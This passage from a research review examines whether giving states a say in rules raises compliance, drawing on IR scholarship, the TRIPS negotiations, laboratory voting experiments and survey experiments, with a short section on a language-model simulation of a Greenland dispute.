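Legal scholars and psychologists give more weight to acceptance. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the lawyer Thomas Franck argued that states feel a pull to comply with a rule, even when no police force enforces it, if they believe it was made through a proper process. The pull is stronger when the rule is clear, carries recognised signs of authority, treats like cases alike, and follows accepted procedures for making rules. Only the last of these has much to do with having a say. A dominant power might therefore gain as much compliance from clear rules and consistent licensing as from more consultation.

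Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) distinguishes between obeying out of fear, out of self-interest and out of a belief that one ought to obey. As with Lake's bargain, the most informative case is a state that follows a rule even though breaking it would be safe and profitable. Hurd's main example is sovereignty, since strong states mostly leave their weak neighbours' borders alone. A sceptic can usually find some hidden drawback to breaking the rule that explains this restraint.

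The evidence on fair procedure comes mainly from studies of individuals. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and questioned 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and this view of the authorities mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be punished. It depended heavily on fair treatment, including a chance to give their side, even when the decision went against them. The study relied on self-reports and mostly covered minor offences such as speeding and littering.

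It is unclear how far this applies to states. The diplomats who attend a consultation are seldom the officials who inspect cargo, and the firms that bear the cost may not have been consulted. The effect seems most plausible in licensing offices, where officials have discretion and may know their foreign counterparts. Taking part could also help a government defend a rule to its voters, which would make complying politically easier even if no one in the ministry thought the rule more legitimate.

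### Equal votes and unequal power

Members of the GATT had one vote each, and from 1959 they took decisions by consensus, so any member could formally block one. *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (Steinberg, 2003) argues that members bargained in two ways under this procedure. In law-based bargaining, states relied on their legal rights, and every member gained from the roughly balanced results. Bargaining became power-based when strong states brought in outside threats and inducements, which made the results lopsided and could leave some members worse off. The paper finds that states launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them, and settled the binding rules, through power-based bargaining.

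Steinberg calls the system "organized hypocrisy". Powerful states kept the consensus procedure partly because it gave them information they used to set the agenda. What weaker states reveal when they have a say can therefore help a hegemon learn how much it can demand, as well as where a rule needs fixing.

The 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, came out of this system. Governments adopted it at the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). TRIPS requires WTO members to offer patents lasting at least twenty years in nearly all fields of technology, including medicine. India had allowed patents only on the processes for making medicines, so its companies could legally make cheap versions of drugs patented elsewhere. According to Beder's *Uruguay Round Negotiations*, companies in rich countries held about 96 per cent of all patents,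 so most developing countries expected to pay more and gain little.

Beder, a critic of business influence over government, describes American trade retaliation against South Korea and Brazil before the Uruguay Round opened in 1986, and later measures that cost countries such as Mexico, Thailand and India millions of dollars. According to Steinberg, whom Beder quotes, American officials settled in 1990 on a tactic that some of them called "the power play". They would combine all the agreements into one package. The United States and the European Community would accept it and withdraw from their old GATT commitments, which would leave them free to raise tariffs against any country that stayed out. By October, SUNS (1990), a news bulletin on trade and development, was reporting the plan for a "single undertaking".

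Under the plan, developing countries could still withhold their consent, but they would lose more by doing so because the two largest markets could form a new group without them. In return, they received concessions, mainly promises of better access for their textiles and farm goods.

The consensus rule even worked against developing countries once a draft existed. The GATT secretariat controlled the text, and a country that wanted to change it needed everyone's agreement. Beder quotes a senior American trade official as saying that, in effect, only the United States and possibly the European Union could get such a change. *Trade-Related Agenda, Development and Equity (T.R.A.D.E.)* also points to informal processes, which made it hard for developing countries to benefit from their numbers.

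Developing countries adopted the rules at different speeds. Brazil passed a new patent law in 1996, well before its deadline. India failed to set up an interim system for drug patent applications, lost a WTO case over it, and introduced full patents on medicines only in 2005, when its transition period ran out.

Open resistance grew with the AIDS epidemic. South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make medicines cheaper. Drug companies sued to stop it, and the United States applied trade pressure. The companies dropped their case in April 2001 after an international outcry. That November in Doha, WTO ministers declared that members should interpret TRIPS in a way that supports public health. They confirmed that a government may license other firms to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, on grounds it chooses.

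The declaration left the text of TRIPS unchanged, but it made developing countries much more confident about using the exceptions. Their formal rights were no stronger than in 1994, but the American and European bargaining position had changed because both wanted to start a new trade round in Doha and needed every member's consent. A veto gives weaker states more leverage over a state that wants a new agreement than over one that can offer access to its market in another forum.

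Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that the rules of these organisations can help balance power, and they reject the view that the organisations are puppets of the great powers. Doha gives some support to their argument, and the Uruguay Round gives more support to Steinberg's.

TRIPS shows that giving countries a voice without influence can lead them to pass new laws without ending the dispute. It is weaker evidence that people resisted because the process was unfair, because patents would have raised the price of medicines even if poor countries had freely voted for the rules, and the epidemic made that cost far more visible.

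### What voice costs

Giving each government a veto over the rules can make them hard to update. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that consensus favours the status quo and can make change extremely difficult, and that members differ in their ability to keep up a veto. If each government had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposed update to a control list, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be 59 per cent in a group of five, 35 per cent in a group of ten and 4 per cent in a group of thirty. Bargaining can improve these odds, but each government can then demand concessions in return for not using its veto. When a technology changes quickly, an outdated list may control little that matters, and buyers can stock up while governments negotiate an update.

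Unanimity also tends to weaken rules, because the least willing member sets the limit, but a weaker rule can stop more shipments if more suppliers obey it. Suppose a strict rule would stop 10 shipments if every supplier obeyed, but only half do, so it stops 5. A looser rule that would stop 6 with full compliance stops 5.4 with 90 per cent compliance. The case for the looser rule is stronger if buyers can switch to suppliers that ignore the strict one, which may then stop almost nothing. At a chokepoint with only one supplier, only that supplier's government has to agree, and giving ten others a veto adds delay for little benefit.

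*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* suggests keeping consensus but making clear that members could resort to a vote. This would make it harder for a lone objector to hold out, but it would also weaken the protection a veto gives small states.

### When a weaker state's voice supports the hegemon

In *Subordinate-State Agency and US Hegemony*, Kat argues that the choices of subordinate states can strengthen or weaken the hegemonic system itself. Researchers usually study how weaker states influence the hegemon for their own benefit. Kat compares Colombian consent with Bolivian dissent. Colombian governments sought large-scale American military aid from the late 1990s and built much of their security policy around it. Bolivia under Evo Morales expelled the American ambassador in 2008 and ended cooperation with the US drug enforcement agency.

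On this account, a weaker state can help sustain hegemony by using its voice. A government that negotiates an exemption from an American export rule gets relief but also treats Washington as the proper authority to grant it. Its firms then plan around the exemption and have less reason to look for other suppliers. The weaker state may therefore lose some of its ability to exit, which gave its complaints force. The hegemon gains from listening even when it makes real concessions.

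The Colombian case cannot show that a say in policy led Colombia to consent, because Colombia was fighting a powerful insurgency and had its own strong reasons to want American help.

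## Laboratory experiments on imposed and chosen rules

Since 1990, economists and psychologists have run dozens of experiments, mostly with students, to see whether people follow a rule more often when they have chosen it. The best-known experiment found a large effect, but the results overall are much more mixed.

### The two standard games

Most of the experiments use one of two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the version used in *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), each player got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator 10. A player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get fewer points if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

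A public goods game creates the same conflict in a larger group. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 16. If nobody gives, each keeps 10. A player who keeps all 10 while the other three give everything ends up with 22, so each player gains by free-riding.

Allied export controls resemble these games if every supplier wants to deny a buyer the technology but would prefer that the others give up the sales. The experiments therefore apply better to allies that share the hegemon's aim than to allies whose governments don't want the restriction at all.

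### A vote that a computer could override

Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 276 students at Brown University and divided them into groups of four. The students first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each time with a random partner from their group. By the tenth round, only 7 per cent cooperated.

Each student then voted on a change in the payoffs that worked as a fine. A player who defected against a cooperator would now get 48 points instead of 60, slightly less than the 50 each player got when both cooperated. But a cooperator whose partner defected would still get only 10. A student who cared only about money should therefore cooperate only if they thought their partner was more than about 94 per cent likely to cooperate.

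After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. Otherwise, the computer chose at random whether to apply the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and which payoffs they would play for, but not exactly how the others had voted. They then played ten more rounds.

The override makes it possible to correct for selection. People who vote for a fine may already be more cooperative, and groups with many such people are more likely to adopt one. About 76 per cent of the students in groups that chose the fine had voted for it, compared with 52 per cent in groups where the computer imposed it. Comparing these groups directly would mix the effect of the vote with differences between their members. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way and faced the same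 payoffs, so that only the source of the rule differed. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

| How the group got its payoffs | Students who voted for the fine | Students who voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| The group's vote brought in the fine | 82% | 41% |
| The computer imposed the fine | 58% | 42% |
| The group's vote kept the old payoffs | 24% | 15% |
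| The computer kept the old payoffs | 24% | 4% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated far more when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, while opponents cooperated equally often either way. After weighting the results to the same mix of supporters and opponents, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that the fine raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by about 36 when the computer imposed it. This 14-point difference, the democracy premium, makes the fine's effect about 40 per cent larger.

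The premium among supporters lasted all ten rounds. Among opponents, a gap appeared only for a few rounds in the middle, and it arose partly because opponents in groups that had chosen the fine met more cooperative partners.

A vote also shows students what others in their group want, and this information could explain the premium without any process effect. If a group chose the fine, at least half of its members must have wanted it, so a student had more reason to expect cooperation. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 students in 2009 and told some groups under an imposed fine that at least two members had voted for it. Supporters in these groups cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, well below the 82 per cent among supporters in groups that chose the fine. By this estimate, information accounted for about a fifth of the premium among supporters. The test is weaker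 than the original comparison because it compares students from 2009 with students from 2006.

Dal Bó and colleagues also split the supporters by mathematics score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Among those with high scores, 77 per cent cooperated under a chosen fine and 76 per cent under an imposed one. Among those with lower scores, the figures were 86 and 38 per cent. They took this as further evidence against the information explanation, since better reasoners should learn more from a vote. It is also a reason to doubt that the premium would be large among professional negotiators. However, the subgroups were small, and a separate measure of strategic skill showed no such pattern.

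Groups that split two against two are a useful check because chance alone decided which payoffs they got. Over the ten rounds, cooperation averaged 52 per cent in the tied groups that got the fine through the vote and 44 per cent in those that had it imposed. There were only eleven such groups, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

All the students voted, so the experiment compares a vote that counted with one that a machine discarded. It can't show how people behave when they get no vote. Some of the gap could come from irritation at being overruled, although supporters of the fine got it in both cases.

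### Elected and unelected leaders

Governments usually accept rules through representatives. An experiment at Hamburg University, run with 280 participants between 2016 and 2019, tested whether the premium persists when a representative makes the choice. It used the same fine and the same kind of random override, but one member of each group decided whether to introduce the fine. Some groups elected this leader, and the others got one by lottery. Every group learned its leader's decision, even if the computer then overrode it, so differences in what groups knew about the decision could not explain differences in their behaviour.

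In the first round after the fine was introduced, cooperation was about 17 percentage points higher when an elected leader had introduced it than when the computer had imposed it. When the leader was chosen by lottery, the gap was under one point. The elected leaders had been no more cooperative than other members in the earlier rounds, so how they were chosen seems to have mattered more than who they were.

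The experiment's overall estimate of the premium under elected leaders was much larger, at 47 points, but that estimate also includes the low cooperation in groups whose elected leader rejected the fine, and there were only six such groups. The 17-point gap is more relevant to compliance with a rule that exists. The gap was only weakly significant in the first round, though it widened later.

The premium was especially large among people who had not wanted the fine, which is the opposite of the result at Brown. The conflict between these results matters for technology rules because the states whose compliance is in doubt are usually those that opposed the rule. A hegemon also resembles the leader chosen by lottery more than the elected one, since it has the power to decide but no mandate from the states it binds.

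### Voting combined with penalties

Dominant powers usually back their rules with penalties. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) tested the combination of voting and penalties on 160 Indiana University students in 40 groups of four. The students collected tokens, worth two cents each, from a shared field on a screen. New tokens appeared faster where more remained, so a group that took everything at once earned less.

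After three rounds without rules, twenty groups voted on a harvesting rule, such as waiting 60 seconds before collecting anything. The researchers imposed rules on the other twenty groups, copying them from the voting groups so that both sets had the same mix of rules. In half of the groups in each set, any player could also punish someone else by paying one token to take two from them. After three rounds under these conditions, the researchers removed the power to punish for the last three rounds.

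Groups that had voted on their rule and could punish did best. Groups with an imposed rule and the power to punish did worst, behind those with an imposed rule and no punishment. Once punishment ended, they collected all the tokens in about 125 seconds of the 240-second round, faster than the average of 165 seconds before there were any rules. In the other groups, the tokens lasted about 210 seconds. Players punished each other about equally often under chosen rules (30 times) and imposed ones (36 times), so harsher treatment probably doesn't explain the difference.

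When students voted on a rule but nobody could punish violations, those who had wanted a different rule took more than the chosen one allowed.

Unlike the experiment at Brown, this one did not fully separate the effect of how a rule was chosen from the effect of its content, because the voting groups got a rule their own members had picked and the others got one picked by strangers. But right after learning their rule, both sets of groups rated their approval of it at about 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Differences emerged only after the students had played under the rules, and approval held up best in the groups that had voted and could punish. With ten groups in each of the four conditions, the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

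If governments behaved like these students, a hegemon that imposed a rule might have to keep punishing violations indefinitely, because compliance would collapse whenever it stopped. But the students punished one another as equals, and none of them could write the rule and punish the rest without risking punishment in return.

### Experiments in which voting did not help

Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the premium is not a "stylized fact", meaning a regularity that researchers can take for granted. They cite about two dozen papers with positive effects and more than fifteen with mixed, absent or negative ones. This count probably overstates the evidence for the premium, because striking effects are generally easier to publish than null results.

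According to the review, a vote could increase cooperation in three ways. Cooperative people may be more likely to adopt the rule, a vote may signal that a person intends to cooperate, or taking part may make people more willing to obey. Only the last is strictly a process effect, and many of the studies that found a benefit cannot isolate it. In a 2006 Swiss experiment, for example, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found that mild fines worked much better when groups voted for them, but thought signalling was a likely reason. Signalling could still be useful between states if a vote for a rule reassured allies that a government would enforce it.

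Several studies found that the outvoted minority cancelled the benefit of voting. Markussen and Tyran report that in a 2020 public goods experiment by Carlo Gallier, voting on a weak fine made its supporters more cooperative and its opponents less cooperative by the same amount, and the overall effect was not significant. DeCaro and colleagues describe an earlier study in which groups voted on how much members should invest in a public good. These groups did no better than groups with an imposed target, because the losing voters did not cooperate. Studies of minimum contributions by a team led by Martin Kocher and by Peter Martinsson and Emil Persson also found no clear benefit from letting groups decide.

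These results suggest that majority voting is a poor way to win over reluctant states. A vote might mainly encourage governments that already favoured a control and would probably have applied it anyway, while antagonising those whose cooperation was in doubt.

Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, repeated the Swiss design with Chinese students and workers and found the premium reversed, with participants cooperating most when the rule was imposed on them. They also found that participants who placed more value on accepting authority accounted for the higher cooperation under imposed rules.

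This does not show that China's government would readily accept foreign rules. The participants were following instructions from researchers in their own country, and someone who respects authority at home may deeply resent it from abroad. The results from other countries also don't divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. Markussen and Tyran cite experiments in Uganda and Egypt in which elected leaders got better results than other leaders, but also a field study in Liberia that found no benefit. They think culture probably matters but acknowledge that nobody knows which parts of it do. Most of these countries have only one or two studies, so differences in design could explain some of the variation.

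Two findings in the review are more encouraging for a small club of technology suppliers. In one experiment, voting helped much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, apparently because each vote revealed more about the others' intentions. In another, voting raised contributions only when members could also talk and make non-binding promises. A few governments whose companies make chip equipment could meet both conditions more easily than a large organisation.

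### Games built like treaties

In the experiments described so far, the group's rule applied to every player. Sovereign states can refuse to join an agreement, and some researchers have designed games that give players the same choice.

Dannenberg (2010), in *Voting in International Environmental Agreements*, let players form a coalition whose members voted on how much each had to contribute to reducing pollution. Some coalitions needed unanimity, and others needed a simple or larger majority. Unanimity produced fairly large coalitions that required moderate effort, while majority voting produced small coalitions that required very high effort. Total welfare did not differ significantly, because the extra effort per member roughly made up for the smaller number of members.

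Export controls involve the same trade-off between strictness and participation, but outsiders can do more harm. An outside supplier of chip equipment can sell the machine that a member refused to sell, while outsiders in a pollution game fail to help but do not undo what members achieve.

States often hesitate to join an agreement because they fear bearing its cost alone. Nearly all environmental treaties address this by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. In the earlier public goods example, if only two of the four players give their 10 tokens, each gets back 8 and would have done better to keep them. If three give, each gets back 12. An agreement that binds nobody until three have joined is therefore safe to sign. If exactly three have signed, each also has a reason to stay, because the agreement would lapse if one left, and everyone would end up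 with 10.

In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund studied a version in which the players vote on the minimum participation. Having a say in when a rule starts to bind could reassure a government that fears losing sales to a competitor in another allied country. It would do less for a country with the only supplier, because that country bears most of the cost however many others join.

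Negotiation can also leave a group worse off if it fails. *Climate Negotiations in the Lab* reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a collective target without knowing exactly where it lay. Some groups could first vote on how much each member should contribute. The vote had to be unanimous and was not binding, but many groups agreed on the best total and most members kept to the agreement. Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that had never voted. Failure may have destroyed trust, or these groups may have contained less cooperative people from the start.

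The groups that agreed usually divided the work so that each member bore the same cost, even when a different division would have earned the group more. Allied governments might insist on something similar. The most effective chip control could place nearly all the losses on one country's exporter, and that country might reject it as unfair even if the alliance would gain overall.

Some agreements use a threat to hold members together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, examined whether linking trade to a shared goal, such as limiting climate change, makes countries cooperate on both. In theory, the link at best makes both a good and a bad outcome possible, with no reliable way to steer players to the good one. In the laboratory, linking sometimes helped and sometimes did harm, depending on how large the gains from cooperating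 on trade were relative to those from the shared goal. A dominant power that offers market access only to countries that adopt its export controls takes a similar risk, because a failed threat may damage trade without securing the controls.

*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, 2007) studied how weaker players cooperate against a stronger one. A leader could take money from one or both of two other players, who then decided separately whether to resist. Resistance was costly and succeeded only if both resisted, so the leader could take from one player and expect the other not to resist. Leaders took money less often when the other two players could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding. But when leaders could read the messages, they used them to choose whom to target.

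The European Union's attempt to discuss the MATCH Act without provoking Washington fits this pattern, since quiet talks can build joint resistance without revealing which members are wavering. The game also shows that a shared voice may help weaker states refuse a rule. That can be good or bad depending on the rule, but a dominant power cannot assume that more consultation among its allies will bring more compliance.

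### From students to governments

These experiments show that, at least in some groups, people follow the same rule more often when they have chosen it. A say in the rules can therefore increase compliance even when it doesn't change their content. The experiments don't measure how large this effect would be in a ministry.

The small stakes are one reason for caution. At Brown, students earned about $25 on average for little more than half an hour. A student who cooperated under the fine and met a defector lost 30 points, or 60 cents, compared with defecting. Having chosen a rule made some students more willing to take that risk. A government that restricts chip equipment may cost its largest exporter billions, and such a loss could easily outweigh a preference for rules one has helped to write.

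The students who voted also decided whether to cooperate, but diplomats who help write a rule seldom enforce it. Officials also have lawyers, superiors and months to think, which might weaken any emotional reaction.

The experiments could also understate the effect. At Brown and Hamburg, a computer with nothing to gain imposed the fine. A hegemon may profit from its own rule, for example if a control hurts a foreign company more than its American competitors, and governments may resent that far more than a random draw. Countries also deal with each other for decades, so they have longer to build trust or grievances than students in a single session.

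Dal Bó and colleagues suggested applying their results to small settings such as villages and workplaces, and said it was unclear how far the results extended to states. A more relevant experiment would let one player write a rule that benefits itself, and have teams of experienced officials decide how strictly to apply it. If the teams differed only in whether they had helped write the rule, the experiment would test whether having a say in a rule itself affects compliance, under conditions closer to those of a technology regime.

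### Language models in the Greenland dispute

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) used eight large language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, in place of human players. The games simulated the American effort to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO ally of the United States. In each game, models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, they chose from eight actions, including making an offer, appealing to an international institution, making military threats, applying economic pressure and conceding.

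The researchers completed 3,604 games and varied the instructions. Some prompts presented American coercion as a real possibility, some stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, and others did both or neither. In some games, the model playing Russia also had instructions to act as a spoiler.

In the English-language games, which supply the main results, the models chose escalatory actions 10.7 per cent of the time under the neutral prompt, 10.9 per cent under the legal prompt and 28.6 per cent under the coercion prompt. All eight models became more escalatory under the coercion prompt. Adl and Williams expected a disruptive Russia to increase escalation, but the rate was lower in those games, at 16.1 per cent compared with 22.2 per cent.

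Adl and Williams interpret the rise in escalation under the coercion prompt partly as backlash, but the figures can't confirm this because they combine all six roles, so an American threat and a Danish act of resistance both count as escalation. The prompt also told the models that the situation was coercive, and they may simply have continued the story to match that description.

The data also have problems. The archive holds 3,615 game files, including 11 repeated runs. Adl and Williams class 2,185 of the files as real model output, 1,160 as the product of a mock program that stood in for the models, and the rest as uncertain. The English-language sample still contains 317 of the mock games. The weakest result concerns 58 games in which the United States won concessions without threats. Forty-nine of them used Danish or Chinese prompts, and no game in those languages qualifies as real model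 output.

Even with clean data, the simulation would be evidence about models rather than states. The models learned from text how people expect the US or Danish government to behave, and some of that text was probably about this dispute. They had no voters, exports or soldiers to lose, and the researchers inferred the models' preferences from values they had assigned themselves. Adl and Williams state that those preferences belong to a model with a particular role prompt, not to the country it plays.

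The results are more useful to a government that might ask a language model for advice. The share of escalatory choices ranged from 8.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7 per cent for Kimi K2.6, and the prompt's wording changed the choices considerably. An adviser who described a dispute as coercive could therefore get more aggressive suggestions than one who began with the law. The simulation does not test the democracy premium, because it never varied whether Denmark or Greenland had a say in a rule.

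## Survey experiments and cross-national statistics

Survey experiments vary one detail of a situation at random and compare people's answers. Unlike the students in the laboratory games, respondents have no money at stake. But the disputes can be real, and people bring their own feelings about the United States or China to them.

Survey experiments can isolate backlash if they vary only whether someone intends to apply pressure. In three experiments published in 2023, Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman compared coercive threats with otherwise equivalent situations in which nobody was trying to coerce. People were more defiant when they faced a threat, which Powers and Altman attribute to reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that someone else is trying to restrict. A minister who acts on that urge may lose an export market, a risk that survey respondents don't face.

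### Chinese opinion during the trade war

Surveys about real disputes rarely separate pressure from its cost so cleanly. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three experiments run in China during its trade war with the United States. Each surveyed about 3,000 people through an online crowdsourcing service, and respondents were younger and better educated than the average citizen. A randomly chosen group first read that the United States had raised its trade barriers. All respondents then rated what China should do about its own barriers, from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

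| Survey | Average without the reminder | Change with the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

The effect was much the same under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In the second survey, some respondents read that the United States had raised barriers against all its main trading partners, and others read that it had singled out China. Support for open trade was slightly lower in the second group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

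The first column of figures shows a much larger drop than any reminder produced. Among people who had read no reminder, support for open trade fell by about two points between the first two surveys. In that period, Washington raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese exports and effectively barred American firms from dealing with Huawei. The surveys had different respondents and took place at different times, so other events may have contributed to the drop, but it suggests that the experiments understate how people react to actual tariffs and restrictions.

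Steinberg and Tan added a parallel test on technology to the first two surveys. People who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. In Argentina, a polling firm questioned 1,216 people in December 2019, days after Trump announced higher tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium. There too, support for freer trade was lower, by 7.6 percentage points, among those who were told about the tariffs.

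People might respond this way because they want to retaliate against the United States, or because bad treatment by one country makes them less willing to cooperate with any country. To distinguish between these explanations, the 2021 survey also asked about trade with the United States. The reminder lowered support for trade in general by 0.90 points but support for trade with the United States by only 0.17. Steinberg and Tan calculate that the wish to retaliate accounted for about 9 per cent of the overall effect, and they think a general turn against openness explains much of the rest.

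That calculation probably understates retaliation. Respondents who had read no reminder already rated trade with the United States only 2.6 out of 10, so a reminder could not lower the rating much. The survey also asked about trade in general first, and Steinberg and Tan accept that the opposite order might have raised the share to nearly 40 per cent. If even part of the general effect is real, however, American restrictions could reduce other countries' business in China. A Dutch or Japanese supplier might lose Chinese customers over a rule that its own government had opposed.

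These experiments can't show how much of the reaction was backlash. Tariffs hurt Chinese exporters, so wanting to respond in kind may be a considered reaction to the loss. China was also the target of the measures, whereas the Netherlands and Japan are being asked to help carry out measures against another country.

In the second survey, some people who read about American barriers also read that raising China's tariffs in return would break World Trade Organization rules. Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than among people who read only about the barriers, which offset more than half of the drop caused by reading about them. China had chosen to join the organisation, so people may be more willing to hold back when their country has accepted a rule. But the experiment did not test a rule that China had never accepted, and some respondents may simply have worried about the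 consequences of breaking the law.

### Allies caught between two powers

In *How Geopolitics Shapes Policy Preferences of Firms*, Naoi, Ito and Jinji (2026) surveyed Japanese manufacturers with more than 50 employees. The survey took place between April and June 2025, while Tokyo was negotiating with the Trump administration over tariffs. Of the 15,000 firms contacted, 1,855 responded, usually through someone in business strategy or procurement. Each respondent read three scenarios about a disruption to the supply of critical goods. For half of the firms, the cause was the United States, China or a natural disaster. For the other half, it was an unnamed ally, an unnamed non-ally or a natural disaster.

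The disaster makes this design a useful check for backlash, since the firm loses its supplies either way and only the cause differs. If firms resented a deliberate cut-off, they should have asked for a tougher response to it than to an earthquake, but mostly they did not. Across all scenarios, 47.5 per cent wanted the government to use diplomacy and aid, 46.5 per cent wanted subsidies for new suppliers and domestic production, and only 6 per cent wanted tighter restrictions on trade and investment. Support for restrictions was somewhat higher when China or a non-ally had caused the disruption.

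Firms were 6 percentage points more likely to choose diplomacy when an ally was to blame than after a natural disaster. In the same simple comparison, naming the United States or China made no significant difference. Naoi and colleagues conclude that geopolitical causes generally push firms towards diplomacy and away from diversification, but these results support that conclusion less strongly than one would expect. The preference for diplomacy could also arise without any feeling about the ally, because after a natural disaster there is no one to negotiate with.

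The firms were more supportive of diversification when others paid for it. Nearly half would accept no special tax to fund it. The firms also wanted the government to bear slightly more of the cost when an ally had caused the disruption, a shift of about 0.1 on a five-point scale, or 0.23 among firms that trade abroad. These answers are consistent with Clayton and colleagues' model, which implies that firms acting alone will build too few alternatives to a hegemon's supplies.

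Asked separately about each country, the firms rated American policy as slightly more uncertain than Chinese policy, at 7.1 against 6.9 out of 10. Yet only 21 per cent saw the United States as a threat rather than a partner, compared with 66 per cent for China. Firms can therefore see an ally as a partner and still have a reason to look for other suppliers.

A 2022 survey experiment in South Korea tested whether American and Chinese pressure changed public support for joining the Quad, a security grouping of the United States, Japan, Australia and India. Before giving their view, some of the 1,890 respondents read that joining would strengthen the American alliance, some read that China had threatened strong economic sanctions, some read both statements, and some read neither. Among those who read neither, 48.5 per cent supported joining, and the statements, alone or together, did not change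 support by a statistically significant amount. Over three-quarters of respondents already knew about the issue, so the statements may have given them little new information.

Respondents' written explanations suggest that some did react against pressure. Some opposed joining because they did not want South Korea to follow American wishes, while others supported it because they saw China's threat as bullying. Such opposing reactions can cancel out in an average. Views of China mattered much more than the wording of the survey. People who felt very threatened by China were about 47 percentage points more likely to support joining than those who felt very unthreatened, whereas having a job or household purchases tied to China made no clear difference. A government asked to restrict trade with China may therefore find it easier to persuade voters that China is a threat than to compensate them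 for their economic losses.

In *US allies' foreign policy alignment in an era of great power competition*, Lee, Yang and Son also used the Quad to study "audience costs", the support a government can lose at home by aligning with its patron. Such a loss is the kind of cost that turned compliance into refusal in the worked example.

### Pressure from the hegemon's own voters

A dominant power's government also answers to voters, and American voters seem to prefer punishing an uncooperative ally to doing nothing. Osman Sabri Kiratli surveyed 1,502 Americans in December 2024 and summarised the results for European readers the following year in *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*. The survey covered several kinds of uncooperative behaviour and five possible American responses. Each respondent judged five invented cases, in which the ally's offence, type of government,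 military strength and treaty status varied at random.

Respondents' average approval of continuing current policy was 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Approval was 1.6 points higher if Washington cut military support, about 1.4 points higher if it imposed economic measures, 1.2 points higher if it publicly criticised the ally, and 1.1 points higher if it ended the alliance. Of the five offences, buying Russian or Chinese weapons did the most damage to people's view of the alliance, and spending too little on defence did the least. Breaking American sanctions against a third country, the offence closest to ignoring an export control, fell between the two.

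Democratic allies got a small amount of protection. Approval of economic measures was 0.32 points lower on a ten-point scale when the ally was a democracy than when it was authoritarian. That is about a twentieth of the approval such measures received, although Kiratli's summary describes it as a drop of nearly a third. A formal treaty or a strong army made no significant difference.

These answers were easy to give, because nobody told respondents how much punishing the ally would hurt Americans or whether it would work. In survey experiments in Germany and the Netherlands, *Punishment Among Allies* found that support for sanctions against European Union members that break EU rules depended strongly on how effective people expected the sanctions to be. American support for punishing the Netherlands might fall if people knew how much American chipmakers rely on ASML.

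Still, a president who tolerates an ally's refusal may lose support at home. That risk makes punishment more likely and, in the simple condition, compliance more attractive, but it also makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. In another survey experiment, people in an allied country who saw American politics as extremely polarised still expected the United States to keep its existing security commitments, but they were less willing to enter new partnerships with it. A government deciding whether to tie its exporters to American rules for a decade may likewise worry about the next administration.

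### Fair procedure against good results

If voice works partly by making a rule more acceptable, people should think better of an international body when its procedures are fairer, even if its results stay the same. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested this in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), with a survey experiment in four countries. They varied what people read about how economic, security and climate organisations made decisions and how well they performed. Both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people thought the organisations were. This information mattered most for economic bodies and least for climate bodies.

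In an earlier study, Dellmuth and Tallberg gave much less weight to procedure. Using large international surveys on confidence in the United Nations, they found little sign that people trusted it more when it represented their country's interests better. Confidence depended more on how well the UN performed and on whether people trusted political institutions in general.

The two results are compatible, because people in an experiment learn about procedure just before they answer, while few people otherwise know how the UN makes decisions. The experiment is better evidence that procedure can matter, and the earlier study is a reason to doubt that it often does for the general public. Export officials differ from both groups of respondents because they know who wrote the rule they administer and whether anyone consulted them.

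Neither study measured behaviour. Citizens who consider an organisation legitimate may still want their government to ignore its burdensome decisions, and officials may enforce decisions that voters resent.

### Sanctions, aid and the record of compliance

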